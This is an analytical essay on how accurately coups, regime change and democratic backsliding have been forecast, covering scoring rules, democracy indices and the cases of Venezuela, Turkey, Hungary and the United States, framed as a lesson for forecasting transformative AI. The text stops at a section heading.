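# How well regime change and democratic erosion have been forecast, and what the record says about forecasting transformative AI

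## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is graded

Forecasting regime change means stating in advance, preferably as a probability with a date attached, whether a country will replace the rules by which its rulers gain and keep power. Forecasting democratic erosion, which many scholars call backsliding, means doing the same for a slower process, in which an elected government weakens the elections, courts, media and other checks that could stop or remove it. Political scientists have attempted both for decades, using statistical models, surveys of experts and, more recently, prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities.

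People now publish dated probabilities for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. We can't grade those forecasts until the event happens or the dates pass, but we can already grade old forecasts about coups and failing democracies. We therefore examine how accurate the old forecasts were and how much of the answer applies to an event with no close precedent.

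Regime forecasts suit this purpose because the events are rare in any one country but numerous across all of them. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*, found 680 periods between 1900 and 2019 in which a country moved substantially towards or away from democracy. But a forecaster who predicts that nothing will happen in a given country over the next two years is nearly always right, which makes the exceptions hard to predict.

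The events also matter enough for people to try seriously to forecast them. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, home to 41% of the world's population. *Democracy in Decline*, a study of 169 countries from 1999 to 2023, reports a measurable economic decline after democracies turn into autocracies. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* presents month-by-month models built on more than 230 years of political history. It identifies some of the organisations that could use a good warning, including those that want to prevent a coup, support a democratic transition or protect civilians before violence starts.

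Unlike regime change, transformative AI has no past cases. It would probably also be a structural break, a change in the process that generates the data, after which relationships fitted to the past stop holding. A seventh coup in a country that has already had six is not a structural break, because the old pattern still accounts for it. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust, 2018) describes a shift that is a better political example. After 1990, military coups and outright seizures of power by sitting leaders became less common, and scholars turned their attention to democracies that erode gradually. A model fitted to the coups of the 1960s would have included a lot about armies but very little about election law, which is relevant to gradual erosion.

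### Coups, revolutions, removals and erosion

The newspapers use "coup", "revolution" and "regime change" loosely. A forecaster can't, because someone has to decide afterwards whether the event occurred.

Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites "within the state apparatus" to "unseat the sitting executive". "Within the state apparatus" rules out revolutions, which are carried out by masses of people outside the government. It also rules out overthrows by foreign armies, such as the Tanzanian troops who drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979. Iran in 1953 still counts because Iranians did the overthrowing, even though the CIA helped. "Unseat the sitting executive" rules out the self-coup, in which a leader already in office takes powers the constitution does not give. The attempt need not involve bloodshed. It succeeds if the plotters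 hold power for at least seven days, a cut-off that its users admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, 227 of the 457 attempts succeeded.

Even coups can be hard to verify, though they are sudden events with a date and should be the easy case. When Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier datasets and checked the 1,259 alleged coups that still needed verification, they rejected nearly two thirds. For 171 of these, they found no evidence that anything had happened. Another 167 involved no visible attempt to take power. Most of those were plots and rumours, which governments have reasons to invent.

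Erosion is much harder to define. Waldner and Lust describe it as a deterioration of the qualities associated with democratic governance, and count a case only if at least two of these get worse: how competitive elections are, how freely people can participate, and how far officials must answer for what they do. A single dispute over district boundaries therefore does not qualify. The rule is sensible, but applying it takes judgement, and numerical datasets don't remove the ambiguity. Waldner and Lust report a comparison of five indicators in which one recorded moves towards autocracy in 2.5% of cases and another in 11.2%. The indicators correlate at about 0.85 on how democratic countries are, but at only 0.33 on average on which countries are changing. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about how common erosion is simply because they use different indicators.

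One way around this is to set a numerical rule and keep to it. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, collects judgements from thousands of country experts and turns them into scores between 0 and 1. Maerz and colleagues use those scores to identify episodes in which a country becomes more or less democratic. An episode of decline begins when a country's electoral democracy score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score stalls for five years or turns clearly upward. Only 32% of all episodes, in either direction, crossed the line between democracy and autocracy. Many could not have crossed it, because they involved autocracies growing harsher or democracies improving. The start of a decline and the collapse of a democracy are therefore separate events to forecast, with different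 odds.

V-Dem's own forecasters chose a coarser target. In *Varieties of Forecasts*, Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) predict adverse regime transitions, which they define as a fall of at least one level on a four-level scale. The top level is liberal democracy, with free elections, and with courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. Electoral democracy has free elections but weaker constraints. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections without enough freedom around them to make them fair, and a closed autocracy does not let parties compete for executive power. This target gives a clear yes or no each year, but it leaves out serious erosion within a level. It also counts rather different events as the same, because a liberal democracy whose courts weaken and an autocracy that abolishes elections each fall one level.

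### Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary

In all three countries elected leaders, rather than generals, did most of the damage.

In December 1998 Venezuelans elected Hugo Chávez, a former officer who had led a failed coup in 1992. A new constitution followed in 1999. In April 2002 officers removed Chávez, but he was back in power within about two days. His allies packed the supreme court in 2004, and a 2009 referendum ended term limits. Chávez died in March 2013, and Nicolás Maduro narrowly won the election that April. The opposition won control of the legislature in December 2015, but the supreme court stripped the legislature of its powers, joined from 2017 by a rival assembly loyal to Maduro. In July 2024 the electoral council declared Maduro re-elected without publishing detailed tallies. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Maduro and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. Delcy Rodríguez,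 his vice-president, has governed as acting president since 5 January.

Venezuela's acting president, Rodríguez, promised in late October that a "revamped" electoral authority would oversee new elections, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026). Rodríguez set no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026).

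In Turkey, the Justice and Development Party (AKP) won the November 2002 election with 34% of the vote and nearly two thirds of the seats, and its leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, became prime minister in March 2003. A 2010 referendum restructured the senior courts. In 2013 police crushed the Gezi Park protests, and in 2014 Erdoğan became president. The AKP lost its majority in June 2015 and regained it that November. On 15 July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup and failed. During the two years of emergency rule that followed, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In April 2017 voters narrowly approved a powerful executive presidency. Erdoğan won again in 2018 and, after a runoff, in 2023. In March 2025 police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival. Erdoğan's current term runs to 2028.

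In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its small ally won two thirds of Hungary's parliament, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. A new constitution took effect in January 2012. Rahn (2026), in *Hungary*, written for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reports that over the following years Orbán consolidated control over the courts, sidelined non-governmental organisations and muzzled critical media, while the coalition redrew electoral districts in its own favour. Fidesz won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. On 12 April 2026, with turnout at 79%, the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, won 141 of the 199 seats and Orbán's alliance won 52. Magyar became prime minister in May, and the new parliament elected a new president, András Baka, in August.

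On V-Dem's scale, all three countries were electoral autocracies at the end of 2025. Within four months, a foreign raid had ousted one country's president, and voters in another had removed their government.

The capture of Maduro removed Venezuela's leader, but it was not a coup under the definition above, because the main actors were foreigners, as in Uganda in 1979. Nor has it been a regime change so far, since the vice-president, from the same party, took over and ten months later had still not named a date for an election. Someone who predicted in 2025 that Maduro would soon be gone and someone who predicted that the ruling party would stay in power could both claim success. The written rules that decide such disputes are called a question's resolution criteria, and they affect how forecasts are graded more than people expect.

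It is also unclear whether Hungary's election counts as a regime change. Rahn quotes Magyar telling a rally days before the vote that "we will see a change of regime". Strictly, when a government loses an election and honours the result, that is a change of government. Whether it becomes a change of regime depends on what Tisza does with its own two-thirds majority. Tisza owes that majority partly to Fidesz's electoral system, which turned 53% of the list vote into 71% of the seats. Turkey's 2016 coup attempt is easier to grade, since a question about an attempt resolves yes and a question about a successful coup resolves no. But neither question covers the two years of emergency rule that did much to change how the country works.

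### Scores for probabilities

Even when the criteria are clear, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's probability was good, because events with a 10% chance do happen. Grading requires many forecasts, and several measures, because each measure misses something.

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable cases over a given period. If 7 of 169 countries fall a step in a typical two-year window, the base rate is about 4%. Forecasters have to choose which past cases count as comparable, and the set they choose is called the reference class. About half of all the coup attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded succeeded, but 12 of the 18 from 2003 onwards did. Someone judging a new attempt in early 2011 could reasonably have started from either 50% or 67%.

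The hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. A democracy with a steady 2% annual hazard of failing has a 33% chance of failing within 20 years, because 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33. Neither 19 years of survival nor a collapse in the twentieth year would show that the 2% estimate was wrong.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of 100 events given a 30% chance, about 30 should happen. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* reports results from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who survey their colleagues about American democracy. Where the experts gave a bad event less than a 10% chance, their average forecast was 5%, and 3% of the events happened, which is close. But calibration alone is not enough to make forecasts useful. A forecaster who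 gives every country a 4% risk, Denmark and Sudan alike, may be very well calibrated without identifying which countries are at greater risk.

The Brier score punishes that kind of vagueness somewhat. It is the mean squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. With rare events, 0.25 is easy to beat. If the event happens 4% of the time, someone who says 4% for every country averages 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.038 without knowing anything about any particular country. A Brier score for rare events is therefore informative only when compared with the score this constant forecast would get on the same questions.

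AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a model gave a 30% risk to a country that later fell a step, and 10%, 20%, 25% and 40% to four countries that didn't. It ranked the first country above three of the other four, so its AUROC is 0.75. Dividing every probability by ten would make the forecasts far too low but leave the AUROC unchanged, so a model can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

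Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are followed by the event. If a model raises 20 alarms and the event follows 5 of them, its precision is 25%. Calculating precision requires choosing a threshold, the risk level above which the model raises an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more events.

### Why a good model still raises mostly false alarms

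These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. The V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast* reports an AUROC of 0.85 for its combined model in test forecasts from 2010 to 2019, which is strong for politics. A forecaster who knows only the base rate would score 0.50. How useful would a model of about that quality be to someone acting on its forecasts?

If each of 169 countries has a 4% chance of an adverse regime transition over two years, we would expect about 7 countries to have one (169 × 0.04) and about 162 to have none. In this example, the model's threshold is set so that it catches 80% of the transitions and wrongly flags 20% of the other countries. Those rates are illustrative, and if anything slightly generous for a model with an AUROC of 0.85.

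| | Transition follows | No transition | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5.4 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| No alarm | 1.4 | 129.8 | 131.1 |
| Total | 6.8 | 162.2 | 169 |

(Expected numbers; rounding accounts for the small mismatches.)

The model catches four events in five, but it raises about 38 alarms and only 5 or 6 of them are right, so its precision is about 14%.

Nothing has gone wrong here. The quiet countries outnumber the others by 24 to 1, so a modest error rate among them swamps the hits. In general, with base rate *b*, a share *s* of events caught and a share *f* of quiet countries wrongly flagged:

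precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For half of its alarms to be correct while it still catches 80% of events, the model could wrongly flag only about 3% of quiet countries, instead of 20%.

Whether an alarm that is right 14% of the time is useful depends on the consequences of acting on it. That risk is still three and a half times the base rate, while countries without an alarm have a risk of only about 1%. For a foreign ministry deciding where to send an extra analyst, narrowing 169 countries to 38 that include most of the cases seems worthwhile. It would be reckless to impose sanctions or order an evacuation on the same evidence. The Brier score improves only slightly. A forecaster who assigns probabilities of 14% and 1% to the two groups has an expected score of 0.035, against 0.038 for assigning 4% to every country.

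The example also shows that evidence about a forecaster builds up slowly. Seven is only the expected number of transitions in a two-year window. At a true rate of 4%, anything from 2 to 12 would be unremarkable even if countries' fates were independent, so one good or bad window is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Their fates probably aren't independent, because coups and democratic collapses tend to come in waves. V-Dem Institute estimates that the share of countries with an adverse transition ranges from 1.4% to 10%, depending on the year. If the model still caught 80% of transitions and falsely flagged 20% of the other countries, its precision would be about 5% at the lowest rate and 31% at the highest.

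## When democracy indices registered the decline

Researchers usually date a country's democratic decline using a democracy index, a yearly score of how democratic a country is. The index may not fall until years after the damage, and until it does, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Scores can also fall because the people who produce them have become stricter, which can make a mistaken warning look correct.

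The three most relevant indices are V-Dem's, *Freedom in the World* from the American non-profit Freedom House, and Polity from the Center for Systemic Peace. They measure different things, which affects how soon each one falls.

### How the three projects produce a score

V-Dem asks country experts narrow questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Five or more experts typically rate each item independently, according to the statement that accompanied V-Dem's 2026 data. More than 4,200 experts contribute, and Nord and colleagues report that 61% of them were born or live in the main country they rate.

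One expert's 2 may be another's 3, so V-Dem does not simply average the ratings. Its statistical model treats each rating as an imprecise measure of a condition that nobody observes directly. It estimates that condition together with each expert's reliability and the point at which each expert switches from one grade to the next. Some experts also rate several countries, which helps make the ratings comparable across countries, as Gabriel (2016) explains in *Hungary: A Country Report Based on Data 1918-2012*, an early V-Dem publication. V-Dem then combines the results into its indices. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, suffrage, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties, the rule of law, and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive.

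Expert ratings can capture things that laws don't show, such as journalists censoring themselves. They are vulnerable, however, to a change in standards that all the experts share. When only one expert in five grows stricter, the other four mostly outweigh the change. But if all five grow stricter in the same year, the model has nothing to compare them with, and the score falls even if the country hasn't changed.

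Freedom House's analysts use a checklist of 25 indicators, giving each country 0 to 4 points on each, for a total of up to 100 (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary partly free says new report*). For example, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2019* (2019) gave Turkey 2 of the 4 points on whether its current legislators won free and fair elections, one fewer than the year before. Political rights make up 40 of the 100 points and civil liberties 60, and the two subtotals determine whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Older editions lead with two ratings from 1 (freest) to 7, sometimes with a "trend arrow" for movement that did not change the ratings. Freedom House explains its changes in prose each year, so the old editions preserve its reasoning at the time. But because each indicator has only five possible scores, conditions can get quite a lot worse before a country loses a point.

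Polity's coders concentrate on how a country chooses its executive, what limits that executive, and how openly people can compete for power. They score democratic and autocratic features separately, then subtract the autocratic score from the democratic one. In a table on Surf Wiki, Venezuela has 1 democratic point and 4 autocratic ones, for a score of −3, and Turkey has −4. The notes to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity IV Country Report 2010 Series* set the threshold for democracy at +6 and for autocracy at −6. By those thresholds neither country is an autocracy, although Freedom House puts both in the lowest of its three categories. Polity's scale clearly registers a coup or a cancelled election, but a country's score may not change when its government steers advertising money to friendly newspapers, because Polity has no item for media freedom.

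Annual publication adds further delay. V-Dem's scores describe the situation on 31 December, and its report comes out the following March. The capture of Maduro in January 2026 and Orbán's defeat that April will therefore not enter V-Dem's scores until the edition due in 2027.

### What readers could have known at the time

V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset every year, including scores for the distant past. A file downloaded today therefore contains experts' current views of 2010, which a reader in 2011 could not have seen. A statistical model tested on old cases may be learning from judgements that no forecaster had at the time. V-Dem's annual reports also began only in 2017, too late to warn anyone about Chávez. Freedom House's old editions are better evidence of what people knew and when.

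Freedom House downgraded Venezuela from Free to Partly Free in its assessment of 1999, Chávez's first year in office. It worsened the country's political rights rating from 2 to 4 and its civil liberties rating from 3 to 4. It cited Chávez's abolition of congress and the judiciary, and a parallel government of "military cronies".

After that the ratings barely changed as the damage continued. Both were 4 in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2006* (2005), after Chávez's allies had packed the supreme court. Both were still 4 in *Freedom in the World 2008* (2008), which added only a downward arrow for new restrictions on protest, the media and universities. Freedom House's *Venezuela* (2016) gave the country 35 points out of 100 for 2015 and still called it Partly Free. Freedom House moved it to Not Free in the assessment of 2016, after the government had avoided scheduled elections and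 shut down the opposition-controlled legislature. Caracas Chronicles' *Taking the 'Competitive' out of 'Competitive Authoritarianism'* (2017) said the rankings were "finally catching up" after seventeen years of chavismo.

It would be unfair to count all seventeen years as delay. In December 2015 the opposition won a legislative election and both sides broadly accepted the result, which suggests that voters still had some say. The 2016 date is about right if a regime becomes autocratic when it stops holding elections it might lose, but someone who gives more weight to the courts would choose 2004 and consider Freedom House twelve years late.

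Turkey's Freedom House score fell slowly from 66 points in 2006 to 53 before the coup attempt, then dropped by 15 points in 2016 and another 6 in 2017, according to The Globalist. By 2014, while Erdoğan was still prime minister, Hürriyet Daily News' *US NGO labels Turkey only ‘partly free,’ cites declines in freedoms* had reported on a Freedom House edition that criticised a serious decline in civil liberties and political rights and the jailing of hundreds of journalists, academics, politicians and officers. Freedom House changed Turkey's category only in *Freedom in the World 2018* (2018), which rated it Not Free for 2017. The reasons included the referendum on the presidency and the mass replacement of elected mayors.

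V-Dem's data give earlier dates, but with hindsight. Using data that ran to 2019, Maerz and colleagues date the start of Turkey's decline to 2007 and the breakdown of its democracy to 2014, three years before Freedom House changed the country's category. Their dates don't show that anyone using V-Dem would have warned of a decline in 2007.

Hungary has the widest gap between what Freedom House wrote and how it classified the country. In its assessment of 2010, the year Fidesz won its two-thirds majority, Freedom House described a media council under the ruling party's control and a constitutional amendment that curtailed the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction. It gave Hungary a downward arrow but left both ratings at 1, the best possible. Freedom House did not move Hungary to Partly Free until its assessment of 2018, when the country's score fell from 72 to 70. Daily News Hungary puts the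 total loss since the 2010 election at 20 points, so most of the decline happened while Hungary was still rated Free.

Freedom House also publishes *Nations in Transit*, a separate study of formerly communist countries. *Explaining Eastern Europe*, published in July 2018, quotes its finding that Hungary's score had fallen for ten consecutive years. The first of those falls must have come before Fidesz won in April 2010, so it can't have been a response to Orbán's new government. *Nations in Transit 2020* downgraded Hungary from "semi-consolidated democracy" to "transitional or hybrid regime".

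In September 2016, six years into Orbán's rule, an archived V-Dem country report by Gabriel described Hungarian democracy as "slowly and marginally declining" and the country as "credibly democratic now", while warning that the new constitution put this in doubt. The report's data ended in 2012, so its readers were working with figures nearly four years old. Using the 2026 data, Nord and colleagues find that Orbán took a little over four years to do about as much damage to democracy as the United States suffered under Trump's second term. The two assessments cover different periods, so they don't prove that V-Dem revised its scores for the early years downwards.

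| Country | Source | First clear fall | Change of category | Delay after a key act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Freedom House, at the time | 1999 | 1999, to Partly Free; 2016, to Not Free | None after the 1999 dismissal of congress; 12 years after the 2004 court-packing |
| Venezuela | V-Dem, 2026 data | Not established | Electoral autocracy by 2025 | Not established |
| Turkey | Freedom House, at the time | By 2014 in its text; 2016 as a large drop | 2017, to Not Free | 7 years after the 2010 court referendum |
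| Turkey | Maerz and colleagues, in hindsight | 2007 | 2014 | 4 years after the 2010 court referendum |
| Hungary | Freedom House, at the time | 2010, as an arrow only | 2018, to Partly Free | 8 years after the two-thirds majority |
| Hungary | V-Dem, 2016 report and 2026 data | Slight decline by 2012 | Electoral autocracy by 2025 | Not established |
| All three | Polity | Not established | Not established | Not established |

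(Years are those the scores describe. Publication usually came early in the following year.)

The V-Dem entries for 2025 give only a latest possible date for the change of category, and Polity's scores of −3 and −4 confirm large falls without dating them. The Freedom House rows give firmer dates. Its analysts noticed the trouble in Venezuela and Hungary in the same year, but the category changes took most of a decade or more to follow. Someone who predicted in early 2011 that Hungary would stop being Free within five years would have been wrong, despite having read the situation well.

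### How the definition changes the verdict

A forecasting question that counts democratic erosion only when a country loses at least 10 Freedom House points in a single year would miss gradual declines, and elected governments that dismantle democracy have good reasons to go slowly. The question would count Turkey's decline in 2016, but not its loss of 13 points over the previous decade. It would also miss Hungary's loss of 20 points over most of a decade, almost as much as the 21 points Turkey lost in 2016 and 2017.

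Maerz and colleagues avoid this by adding up small falls and counting an episode once they total at least 0.10 on the Electoral Democracy Index. But this means nobody can be sure an episode has begun until much later. If a country loses 0.02 a year, it reaches the threshold in its fifth year, and the dataset then backdates the start of the episode to the first. According to Nord and colleagues, 24 countries were at least halfway to the threshold in 2025, and eight of those were at least three-quarters of the way. Some will recover, and others may turn out to have been in an episode since 2023.

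Yes-or-no measures of democracy produce larger disagreements. Maerz and colleagues count 65 democratic breakdowns between 1900 and 2019 and check whether three older datasets also record a breakdown during each episode. Polity, with its threshold at +6, records one in 30 of the 65 episodes. The Boix, Miller and Rosato measure records one in 26 episodes, and the Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland measure in 11, partly because it covers only 1946 to 2008.

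Even within one dataset, countries near the threshold between two categories are hard to classify. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies in 2025, but say the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95 given measurement error. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary. For grading forecasts, it seems better to report the change in the underlying score, with its uncertainty, alongside any change of category.

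### Did the countries change, or the raters?

In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether the falling scores reflected real change in the countries. Scholars and journalists were by then talking constantly about democratic backsliding. This might have led raters to mark countries down for conduct they would have overlooked in 2000, which would have lowered scores everywhere. Little and Meng built an index using only observable features of democracy, which don't depend on a rater's judgement, and found little change over recent decades.

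Carl Henrik Knutsen and nine co-authors, a group that included all five of V-Dem's principal investigators, replied that this index had problems of its own. According to *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024), Knutsen and his co-authors objected to how Little and Meng had defined democracy, to how they had chosen and combined their indicators, and to the index's coverage of countries. Little and Meng themselves did not consider the index an adequate yearly measure. The objections are fair, but the original worry remains, because flaws in this index do not show that the experts' standards held steady.

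Weitzel and colleagues therefore tried to test the raters' standards directly. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict each index from 26 observable indicators. Most of the indicators came from elections, such as the vote and seat shares of the largest parties, how often power changes hands and whether elections take place on schedule. They trained it only on data from before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding, then used it to predict scores for 167 countries from 2000 to 2022. In effect, the predictions estimate what each index would have been if raters had kept scoring observable facts as they did in the twentieth century.

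| Index, rescaled to 0–1 | Published world average | Average predicted from observables |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, electoral democracy | 0.531 in 2012, 0.494 in 2022 | 0.553 in 2017, 0.542 in 2022 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 in 2005, 0.526 in 2022 | 0.652 in 2017, 0.641 in 2022 |
| Polity | 0.710 in 2015, 0.705 in 2018 | 0.710 in 2016, 0.688 in 2022 |

(The first figure in each cell is the peak.)

The observables still show a decline, but it starts later and is smaller than the published one. For V-Dem, they account for a fall of 0.011 from the peak, compared with a published fall of 0.037. Weitzel and colleagues caution against giving much weight to that gap, since nearly all of V-Dem's averages lie within the predictions' margin of error.

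The result for Freedom House is more damaging. Between 2005 and 2022 its average fell by 0.060, while the predicted average rose by 0.034. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that a change in procedure caused the gap. Around the 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions and its coding guidelines, began publishing more detailed scores, and increased its analysts from 14 to 23. By the 2023 edition it had 128. They conclude that Freedom House is probably unreliable for measuring change over time. This is a problem for comparing Venezuela's ratings for 1999 and 2016, which fall on either side of the change, but less of one for Hungary after 2010 or Turkey's collapse in 2016.

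However, the method can miss a kind of damage that is close to the centre of the dispute. If a government captures the courts and the press, election data won't reflect this until the next election, and may not even then. Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in 2010, before it had changed any rules, and again at the next three elections under rules it had written. The seat shares were similar, although the elections were not equally fair. Weitzel and colleagues include Hungary and Turkey, but not Venezuela, in their list of countries that V-Dem's experts scored well below the prediction. We would expect roughly this pattern if the experts were noticing subtle damage that the observables miss, but also if they were too gloomy about governments with a bad reputation.

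Weitzel and colleagues reply that serious damage to press freedom should eventually help the ruling party at the polls, and that the indicators would register it there. They also trained the model on earlier periods of rising democracy and found that it predicted the declines between the world wars and in the 1970s well. This result is reassuring about large collapses but is weaker evidence about gradual erosion, because coups and closed parliaments were much more common in those declines.

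The observable evidence is strong against the claim that elections around the world have stopped working, but it can't settle whether judges in one country have lost their independence. Expert ratings can address that question, but they can't rule out a drift in standards that all the experts share. That drift matters less for the three countries here than for world averages, because the case for decline in these countries rests on events, such as the loss of Venezuela's congress and Turkey's removal of its mayors. Hungary is the hardest case of the three. Its voters removed the government in April 2026, when V-Dem had just classed the country as an electoral autocracy. This does not refute the classification, since an opposition can win an unfair election, but it does count against the view that Orbán could no longer lose.

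Part of the argument is about how to weight countries, not about raters. Nord and colleagues write that democracy is back to its 1978 level for the average person in the world, a measure that gives India and the United States enormous weight because of their populations. If every country counts equally, the world is back to its 1995 level in the same data, about 10% below the peak. The four dissenting investigators prefer equal weights, and point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index between 2024 and 2025. They think the report overstates the global decline.

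### The United States in 2025

The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem calls this by far the country's largest one-year drop since 1789. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores in the dataset show a larger drop from the previous year. V-Dem's model gives a 68% chance that the true 2025 score is between 0.51 and 0.62, and even the top of that range is far below the 2024 score.

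Most of the decline was in checks on the president. The legislative constraints component fell from 0.86 to 0.61, and the judicial constraints component from 0.90 to 0.84. The Electoral Democracy Index fell less than the legislative component, from 0.84 to 0.74, partly because V-Dem's experts rate elections only in years when they happen, so the 2025 score still uses their ratings of the 2024 election.

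With this decline, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years and became an electoral democracy, which counts as an adverse regime transition.

Freedom House recorded a much smaller change. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lowers the United States from 84 points to 81 and still rates it Free, with 32 of 40 points for political rights and 49 of 60 for civil liberties. *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that the fall tied with Bulgaria's as the year's largest among Free countries and left the US score at its lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002. Freedom House attributes the fall to gridlock in Congress, unilateral action by the president, reprisals for nonviolent speech and weaker safeguards against corruption, which overlap with V-Dem's reasons. But Freedom House treats the year's decline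 as part of a 12-point loss over two decades, under presidents of both parties.

The United States lost nearly a quarter of its score on V-Dem's index and changed category, while on Freedom House's it lost less than 4% and stayed in the same category. A forecaster who said in 2024 that the country would drop a category in 2025 was right according to V-Dem and wrong according to Freedom House. Part of the gap is probably because Freedom House's scores generally move slowly, which Weitzel and colleagues also note. Their method can't yet help decide between the two indices, because nearly all its indicators come from elections and the United States held no national election in 2025. The midterms of November 2026 will give V-Dem's experts a new election to rate.

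## Theories that said rich or long-lived democracies do not fail

The structural approach estimates a country's chance of losing democracy from its income, how long it has been democratic and how often its democracy has broken down before. These facts are public, change slowly and do not depend on anyone's opinion of the current president. If they show how much danger a country is in, a forecaster can see it before a democracy index falls. For years they also supported the view that some democracies were safe. The political scientist Rachel Beatty Riedl, quoted by ZME Science, describes two empirical "rules" that the field relied on: advanced industrial democracies do not break down, and neither do democracies that have lasted at least 50 years.

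### Income and the $6,055 threshold

The best-known evidence that rich democracies do not fail comes from Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*. They classed 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year from about 1950 to 1990, then counted how often democracies fell at each level of income per head. They measured income in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

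| Income per head | Years of democracy observed | Breakdowns | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

Przeworski and Limongi concluded that democracy was "impregnable" in rich countries. The richest democracy to fall in their data was Argentina, which had a per capita income of $6,055 in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level without a breakdown, while 39 of the 69 democracies below it fell.

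They claimed that wealth protects a democracy that already exists, not that getting richer makes a country democratic. Dictatorships in their data fell at all sorts of incomes, and some, such as Singapore's, survived at incomes far above the level at which democracy was the more common regime. To explain why wealth would protect democracy, they tentatively suggested that groups can either accept election results, and some share of the national income, or fight for all of it. Fighting is less worthwhile in a rich country because the extra income matters less to people who already live well and the economy takes longer to recover.

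This seems to explain well why rich countries have few coups and civil wars. It is less clear why wealth should protect them from an elected leader who takes over the courts and rewrites the electoral law, because that leader gains most of the power a coup or civil war could win, without having to fight.

The record of zero breakdowns is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true risk of breakdown is *h* a year, the chance of seeing none in 736 years is (1 − *h*)⁷³⁶, which is still 5% when *h* is 0.41%. The data are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 1 in 250, which would produce about three breakdowns among 40 rich democracies in 20 years. The evidence is weaker still because this calculation treats each year as an independent test, while the 736 years came from only 32 democracies during a single geopolitical period, the Cold War.

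### Does a democracy become safer with age?

Old democracies fail less often than new ones, but that could be because the fragile ones have already failed. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) therefore separated democracies that survive because they are consolidated, meaning durably secure, from those that survive because circumstances happen to be favourable.

Suppose half of all new democracies are consolidated from the start and never fail, while each of the others has a 3% chance of failing each year. After 20 years, 54% of the fragile democracies would remain. They would make up about 35% of all surviving democracies, down from 50% at the start, so two decades of elections would provide only limited reassurance about a country.

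Svolik's later paper, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), uses a change-point model to find an age at which the risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays down. It also separates military coups from executive takeovers, in which an elected leader abolishes or manipulates elections. Svolik's summary, *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), counts 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008, including 55 coups and 27 executive takeovers.

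Democracies become less vulnerable to coups as they age. After about two decades, the yearly risk falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200, which lowers the chance of a breakdown over the following 20 years from 46% to 10%. But Svolik found no such drop for executive takeovers, which were more common in countries with rich natural resources or a presidential constitution. This evidence suggests that a democracy's age is little help in predicting executive takeovers, now the typical kind of failure.

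Treisman (2021), however, found in *Is democracy in danger?* that longer democratic experience was also associated with fewer takeovers. He modeled the two kinds of breakdown separately, and the effect on takeovers was statistically significant on two of three indices.

### The theories applied to Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary

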